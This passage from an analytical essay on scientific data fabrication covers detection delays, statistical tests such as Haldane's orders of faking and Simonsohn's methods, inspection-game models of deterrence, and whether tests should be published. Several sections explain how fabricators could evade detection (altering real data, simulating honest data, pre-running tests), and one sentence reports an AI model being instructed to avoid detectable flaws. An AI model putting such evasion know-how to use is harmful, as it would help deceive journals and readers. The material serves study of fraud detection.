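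By comparison, psychology's main database, PsycINFO, recorded only 31 retractions in 2015 against 136,191 publications, or about one for every 4,400. The fields and types of misconduct differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that routine checks catch much that ordinary scrutiny misses. John Carlisle's examination of patient data at *Anaesthesia* suggests the same.

Even these checks give only a lower limit on the amount of fabrication. An auditor can compare a trial's data with hospital records, and an image editor can spot a copied patch, but either may miss a fabrication designed to pass that check.

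### How long exposure takes

The time between the first suspect work and public exposure has ranged from months to decades. Francesca Gino denies fabricating data.

| Researcher | Earliest work in question | Exposure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael LaCour | December 2014 | May 2015 | 5 months |
| Jan Hendrik Schön | End of 1999 | 2002 | Over 2 years |
| Francesca Gino | 2012 | 2023 | 11 years |
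| Diederik Stapel | 1996 | 2011 | 15 years |
| Yoshitaka Fujii | Early 1990s | 2012 | About 20 years |

Some frauds go undetected for longer than a career. The Conversation gives the example of Piltdown man, the supposed remains of an early human that came to light in England in 1912. Scientists didn't expose them as fake until 1953. The psychologist Cyril Burt died in 1971, before anyone seriously questioned his influential work on the inheritance of IQ, and by the time they did, somebody had burnt his records. The article concludes that much of his data was fraudulent, even though his results may well have been correct.

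A long delay does not always mean that a fabricator hid the evidence well, as the early warnings about Fujii show. Investigations can also be slow. *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry* reports that those by the Office of Research Integrity took an average of 20 months between 2001 and 2010, and that some took at least nine years.

Most retractions come much sooner than Stapel's or Fujii's did. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports that half of the retractions for misconduct came within 18 months of publication, though the longest delay for any retraction was more than 18 years. These figures make exposure look faster than it is, because they can't yet include a fabricated paper from 2020 that nobody exposes until 2040.

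The early retractions still suggest that the risk of exposure is greatest soon after publication. If it stayed equally small every year, the delays would be spread over decades. Part of the pattern arises because journals retract recent papers in large batches, and many of the retractions were for plagiarism or other problems unrelated to invented data. But new papers also get more attention, and an invented study that goes undetected for its first few years may get little further checking unless its author comes under suspicion for something else. The committees that investigated Stapel went back to papers from the 1990s only after his students had reported problems in much newer data.

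## What a fabricator who knows the tests must still get right

We can't tell from known cases how likely a careful fabricator is to get caught, but a general argument suggests that even a careful one takes a considerable risk. Real data have more regularities than anyone can list in advance, and a fabricator can't correct a published dataset when somebody invents a new test. The argument is strongest for people who invent detailed data from scratch and publish all of it, and much weaker for those who alter a few real answers, use a good simulation or publish only summary statistics. It also assumes that somebody will run the tests, and readers often have little reason to.

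### Understanding the subject and sampling error

According to Simonsohn, anyone who wants to fabricate data undetectably needs a good understanding of the subject and of sampling error. Understanding the subject means knowing what values the measurements usually take, how often extreme values occur, and which measurements are correlated and how strongly. Understanding sampling error means knowing how much the results should vary by chance, given the study's design and sample size.

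Answers to even a simple question contain patterns that a fabricator can miss. In Dirk Smeesters's data, too few of the prices that participants supposedly offered for two T-shirts were round. A fabricator who knew that people like round prices could have added some at random. But some people like them more than others do, so someone who names a round price for one shirt tends to name one for the other too. When Simonsohn repeated the study, the correlation between naming a round price for one shirt and naming one for the other was 0.62. In Smeesters's data it was −0.04, and adding round prices at random would not have raised it.

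Sampling error can also be harder to imitate than it looks. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane explained why in a comic 1941 essay, reprinted in The Longest Now's *J. B. S. Haldane on Statistical Fraud* (2012). In it, a dishonest biologist asks a mathematician how to fake a breeding experiment in which theory predicts four types of offspring in fixed proportions. The mathematician advises against reporting exactly the predicted numbers. Honest counts of four types have 3 degrees of freedom, so their chi-square averages 3, with a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4. He recommends totals that give a chi-square between 1 and 6, and calls this first-order faking.

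A suspicious reader might also check the separate families that make up the total. For *n* families, the chi-squares should add up to about 3*n*, with a standard deviation of √(6*n*). For 20 families, that is 60, with a standard deviation of about 11. Getting this sum right is second-order faking. Third-order faking also gives the individual deviations the right spread, so that they don't all miss the prediction by a similar amount. Franz Moewus, who counted algae in Berlin, had evidently not managed second-order faking. The mathematician estimates that if everyone on Earth repeated Moewus's work once a month for 10¹² years, they might expect one fit as good as his.

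The mathematician T. W. Körner reprinted the essay in a textbook and added that "the statistical war against fraud is now over and the cheaters have won". He reasoned that computers now easily do the large amount of calculation that higher-order faking once required. He was right that fabricators could use computers this way, but many didn't. Smeesters and Yoshitaka Fujii both had access to computers, and statistical checks still helped expose them. A fabricator also has to know that the round prices for two T-shirts should be linked before he can use a computer to link them.

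### The argument from many regularities

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, argues more generally that each fact is connected with so many others that a liar can't foresee everything that would have to change for the lie to be plausible. He imagines someone telling a geologist that a pebble comes from a beach at Half Moon Bay. The geologist might see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock, or not worn enough, although the liar had no idea that a pebble could show where it came from.

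Applied to research data, the argument has three premises:

- Real data obey many regularities, including some that nobody has noticed yet.
- People who invent data can deliberately reproduce only the regularities they know about.
- Published data stay the same, while researchers keep inventing new tests.

If these are all true, a fabricator's risk of exposure should grow over time, and fabricators who publish more of their data should face a greater risk.

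Some fabrication tests were invented long after the data they were used on. Gregor Mendel published his pea counts in 1866, more than thirty years before statisticians had the chi-square test that Ronald Fisher used on them. Whether or not anyone altered the counts, nobody could have prepared them for that test. The most improbable of Lawrence Sanna's results came from a paper published in 2003, nine years before Simonsohn described his method. But these examples are well known because the tests found something, so they don't show how often a new test exposes an old fabrication.

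Someone also has to run the new tests on old papers. Suppose that researchers invent a new test every five years, and that each catches 20 percent of the fakes that passed the earlier ones. After 30 years, running all six tests on every old paper would have caught 74 percent of the fakes, while running each test on a random 5 percent of old papers would have caught only 6 percent. Software that checks thousands of papers automatically makes the higher figure more realistic, but only for tests that need nothing beyond the published text.

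Exposure may also come too late to matter to the fabricator. *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (Lacetera and Zirulia, 2011) describes the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, who claimed in the early 1900s to have discovered "defensive enzymes", which do not exist. Doctors developed tests for pregnancy and some cancers from his work. Other scientists began to question it in the 1920s, but nobody showed that it was fraudulent until 1998, long after his death.

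Yudkowsky accepts that many lies are never uncovered. Some readers of his essay thought he still overestimated the risk of getting caught, because people rarely check what they hear and liars improve with practice.

### How fabricators can avoid these regularities

A fabricator does not need to know about a regularity to preserve it. Someone who starts with real data and changes a little of it keeps nearly all the regularities of the original. In the invented voting survey that Gordon and colleagues use as an example, the four altered answers reduce the number of intended voters in a group of 48 from 32 to 28. The number of people who say "yes" in a group this size would typically vary by about three from sample to sample:

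$$\sqrt{48\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3}}\approx 3.3$$

If two-thirds of the population intended to vote, an honest sample would contain 28 or fewer such people about 14 percent of the time, so the altered total doesn't stand out. The other 96 answers in the survey are real. An investigator would probably need an earlier copy of the file to find the change.

Similarly, copied data can be caught by comparison if investigators have access to the source. Michael LaCour's critics could match his first round of ratings to an existing survey because its data were available to them. If the ratings had come from a survey nobody else had seen, they could not have made the comparison, though the random changes in the later rounds would still have looked odd.

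A good simulation can also reproduce many regularities at once. A fabricator could save and publish one of the honest versions of Sanna's paper that Simonsohn simulated. Any test that compares a paper with simulated honest data has this weakness, because the same simulation can produce fakes that will nearly always pass. If the simulation draws from real scores instead of a bell curve, the fakes also keep any odd features of those scores.

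A fabricator still needs suitable real data to imitate. For a well-studied task, public datasets provide it. For a new phenomenon, there may be no real data to copy, but investigators don't know what real data should look like either. They have to rely on more general knowledge, as the Beasley committee did when it objected that the breakdowns of Jan Hendrik Schön's insulators followed the wrong statistical distribution.

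Fabricators can also give readers very little to test. The charity table discussed earlier contains only two group sizes, two means and two SDs. Besides the Sanna and Smeesters cases, Simonsohn mentions a third in which he was almost certain of fraud but could not investigate properly without the raw data. He added that the data might instead have cleared the author. When he asked authors for their data, the most common reply was that they no longer had it. He therefore wanted journals to require authors to post raw data unless they had a good reason not to. This would not stop a fabricator with a good simulation, but it would force other fabricators to get many more details right.

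A large dataset may allow fewer separate tests than its size suggests. Haldane guessed that the number of independent checks for randomness grows only as the logarithm of the number of observations. If so, going from 100 observations to 10,000 would only double the number of checks. He was writing about randomness, though, and data on 10,000 people can also contain many relations between variables such as age, income and health.

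### What ten tests can do

Suppose that investigators have ten independent tests, each of which catches 20 percent of fabricated studies. The chance that at least one of them catches a given fake is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

This is the main attraction of using many weak tests. But if each test also flags 5 percent of honest studies, at least one will flag an honest study 40 percent of the time:

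$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

If 2 percent of studies are fabricated, only about 4 percent of the flagged studies will be fabricated. Investigators could do better by flagging only studies that fail at least three of the ten tests. They would then catch 32 percent of fabricated studies and flag 1.2 percent of honest ones, and about 36 percent of the flagged studies would be fabricated.

All of this assumes that passing one test does not make a fake more likely to pass another. If a single simulation reproduces every regularity the ten tests examine, the gain disappears, because the tests will flag its output no more often than honest data. An informed fabricator can do better still by running the ten tests before publishing and discarding any dataset that fails any of them. About 60 percent of simulated datasets would pass all ten, so finding one would take fewer than two attempts on average.

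Honest researchers can't discard their data in this way, so a fabricator who always does may end up with a suspiciously clean record. The chance that ten honest papers in a row would pass every test is only about 0.6 percent. To avoid such a record, the fabricator would have to let some papers fail a test. Haldane's mathematician similarly recommends keeping the statistics near their expected values, "but not too near".

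### When it pays to fabricate

Fabricators who might get caught have to decide whether the risk is worth taking, and readers have to decide whether checking is worth the trouble. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose that an undetected fraud is worth 1 to its author, that exposure would cost the author 9, and that an honest author with a failed experiment gets nothing. If the chance of getting caught is *c*, the average return from fraud is

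$$(1-c)\times 1-c\times 9=1-10c$$

Fraud is therefore worth the risk if *c* is below 10 percent. More generally, if the gain is *B* and the loss is *g*, the chance of getting caught must be at least *B*/(*B* + *g*) to deter fraud.

That chance depends on both how good the test is and how often people use it:

| Share of fakes the test catches | Share of papers to test for deterrence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
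| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |
| 5% | Testing every paper is not enough |

If preparing for a test reduces the share of fakes it catches from 50 to 5 percent, therefore, no amount of testing will deter someone with these gains and losses. By the rough estimate discussed earlier, investigators discover about 6 percent of the people who fabricate or falsify data. At that rate, fraud would be worth the risk for anyone whose loss from exposure was less than about 16 times the gain.

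The gain from fraud may grow over a career. Zollman (2019), in *The Scientific Ponzi Scheme*, argues that success in science brings resources that make further success easier, which makes fraud more appealing and hard to combat. If a 10 percent chance of getting caught is just enough to deter an early fraud, and the grants it leads to would triple its value, the chance has to rise to 25 percent to deter it.

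These calculations treat the amount of checking as fixed, but readers may check less when they expect less fraud. In Lacetera and Zirulia's model, a scientist chooses between radical and incremental research and privately learns whether it succeeded. If it failed, the scientist can give up or fake a success. A journal may then publish the paper, and a reader decides whether checking it is worth the effort. Lacetera and Zirulia found that there is always some fraud in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Without fraud, readers would have no reason to check, and a scientist whose research failed would then always gain by faking a success.

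When readers do check some papers, they check just often enough to make the scientist indifferent between giving up and faking a success. This is again *B*/(*B* + *g*), or 10 percent in the example. The amount of fraud depends instead on the reader. Let *k* be the cost of checking, *G* the reader's reward for exposing a fraud and *W* what the reader gains from a published success. Lacetera and Zirulia's formulas imply that the share of published papers that are fraudulent is

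$$\frac{k}{G-W}$$

If checking costs 1 and *G* − *W* is 20, for example, 5 percent of published papers will be fraudulent.

The author's penalty does not appear in this formula. If the loss from exposure rises from 9 to 19, readers need to check only 5 percent of papers instead of 10. The fraudulent share stays at 5 percent, but readers miss more of the fraud. A larger reward for exposing fraud would help more, since raising *G* − *W* to 40 would halve the fraudulent share. Real readers probably don't adjust this precisely, so heavier penalties may deter some fraud. Heavier penalties would certainly help if a journal committed to checking a fixed share of papers.

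*Nature Immunology* at one time picked one accepted paper at random before each issue for extra checks, and did not reveal which one. Lacetera and Zirulia found that such checks stop fraud completely if they are frequent enough, which in their example means checking at least 10 percent of papers. Less frequent checks can increase undetected fraud, because readers have less reason to check a paper themselves if they know the journal may already have done so.

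Lacetera and Zirulia assumed that a check always exposes a fraud, and wrote that uncertain detection would not change their results qualitatively, but whether it would depends on how uncertain detection is. For a fabricator who gains 1 if undetected and loses 9 if caught, fraud would be worthwhile even if every reader used a test that catches fewer than 10 percent of fakes.

Their model also has only one reader for each paper. Verbeck (2018), in *The Inspection Game in Science*, considers what happens when there are many. If each of *n* readers independently had a fixed chance *p* of exposing a fraud, the chance that at least one would do so is

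$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 100 readers has an independent 2 percent chance of detecting a fraud, the chance that at least one of them detects it is 87 percent. But checking takes time, and everyone benefits when one person exposes a fraud, so each reader has a reason to leave it to the others.

A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a single check would settle whether a paper is fraudulent, that the answer is worth 2 to every reader, and that whoever checks loses 1. A single reader would certainly check. If two readers can't coordinate and are equally likely to check, the equilibrium chance that at least one checks is 75 percent. With 100 such readers, it falls to about 50 percent. Verbeck suggests that an author might exaggerate a fraud to attract more readers and so reduce the chance of getting caught.

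Free-riding, in which each reader leaves the checking to others, doesn't explain Schön's case well, because dozens of laboratories tried to repeat his work. It seems more likely to keep people from examining data files, which is tedious and usually brings little credit.

### Fabricators who believe they are right

People who fabricate results because they think the results are true may respond less to penalties and rewards. In *On fraud*, Bright (2016) argues that making scientists care more about truth could therefore increase fraud. In his model, scientists investigating the same question each get a private result and then announce an answer, which may differ from that result. The scientific community adopts an answer based on these announcements, for example by majority. Scientists who seek credit want the community to adopt the answer they announced, while those who seek truth want it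 to adopt the true one.

Suppose two colleagues have announced different answers, J and K, and a third scientist will decide the majority. Her experiment supports J, but she believes it went wrong and K is true. If she wants only credit, she will be on the winning side whatever she announces, so even a small risk of punishment is enough to keep her honest. But if she wants the community to believe the truth, she has a reason to announce K, telling what Bright calls a noble lie.

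A scientist could easily have such a belief without being irrational. Suppose that she was 95 percent sure of a hypothesis before she tested it, and that her experiment would give a positive result 80 percent of the time if the hypothesis were true and 5 percent of the time if it were false. After a negative result, the probability that the hypothesis is true is still

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.2}{0.95\times 0.2+0.05\times 0.95}=0.8$$

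She would therefore expect an honest report to mislead her colleagues. Diederik Stapel changed his first few numbers for a similar reason. He thought his reading of the literature justified the result he wanted.

Bright also found that people who care only about truth have a reason to lie in fewer situations than people who want both truth and credit. The temptation disappears if truth seekers are almost certain that their own experiments are right, but he doubted that such confidence would be good for science. He acknowledged that scientists in his model can publish any answer, so it leaves out the temptation to invent striking results because journals prefer them. The model can't show how common noble lies are. In practice, they are hard to distinguish from ordinary fraud, because a scientist who promotes a favourite theory usually gets credit for it too.

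Such fabricators may be particularly hard to catch, because they often know their subject well and replication will support them if they are right.

### Should investigators publish their methods?

Gordon and colleagues point out that the evidence in each exposed case contains "a recipe for thwarting detection" in the next one. They think most known fabricators got caught because they were sloppy, so others can avoid the same mistakes by reading about these cases. Taloni and colleagues showed how effective such instructions can be in a trial where they told an AI model to avoid flaws they had found earlier.

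Keeping one good test secret could make a large difference. Suppose that a fabricator knows nine of the ten tests in the earlier example and prepares for them. If the tenth catches 20 percent of fakes, running it on half of all papers would be enough to deter someone with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9. But it would deter only fabricators who knew that a secret test existed, though it may still catch others.

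Keeping the tests secret also has drawbacks. Chris Hartgerink objects that fewer people would be able to investigate suspicious data. Accused researchers also need to know how a test works to defend themselves. The appeals board in the Imanishi-Kari case could criticise the digit analysis only because it knew how the statistician had chosen and rounded the digits.

Publishing a test also does not help people whose fabricated papers are already in print. When Brown and Heathers published the GRIM test in 2016, it could expose any earlier paper that reported an impossible mean. Publishing a test makes future fabricators somewhat harder to catch, but it lets many more people check the existing literature.

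More people running tests will also mean more false accusations. Gordon and colleagues add that someone willing to commit fraud for the sake of a career might also make a false accusation for the same reason. As precautions, Simonsohn recommends that investigators repeat an analysis on other papers by the same author, compare the results with similar studies by other people, and examine the raw data. He says they should then contact the author privately, allow plenty of time for a reply, and offer to discuss the matter with an adviser who understands statistics. If they are still suspicious, they should tell only the bodies responsible for investigating misconduct.

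Keeping a test secret is easier to justify when a journal uses it to decide which papers to examine more closely, because a flag at that stage need not damage anyone's reputation. Even then, the journal may not need to hide the test. It can publish the test and keep secret which papers it will check, as *Nature Immunology* did, or ask for original records after it has accepted a paper. Fabricators would know what to expect, but they would have to prepare every paper for a check that most papers would never face.
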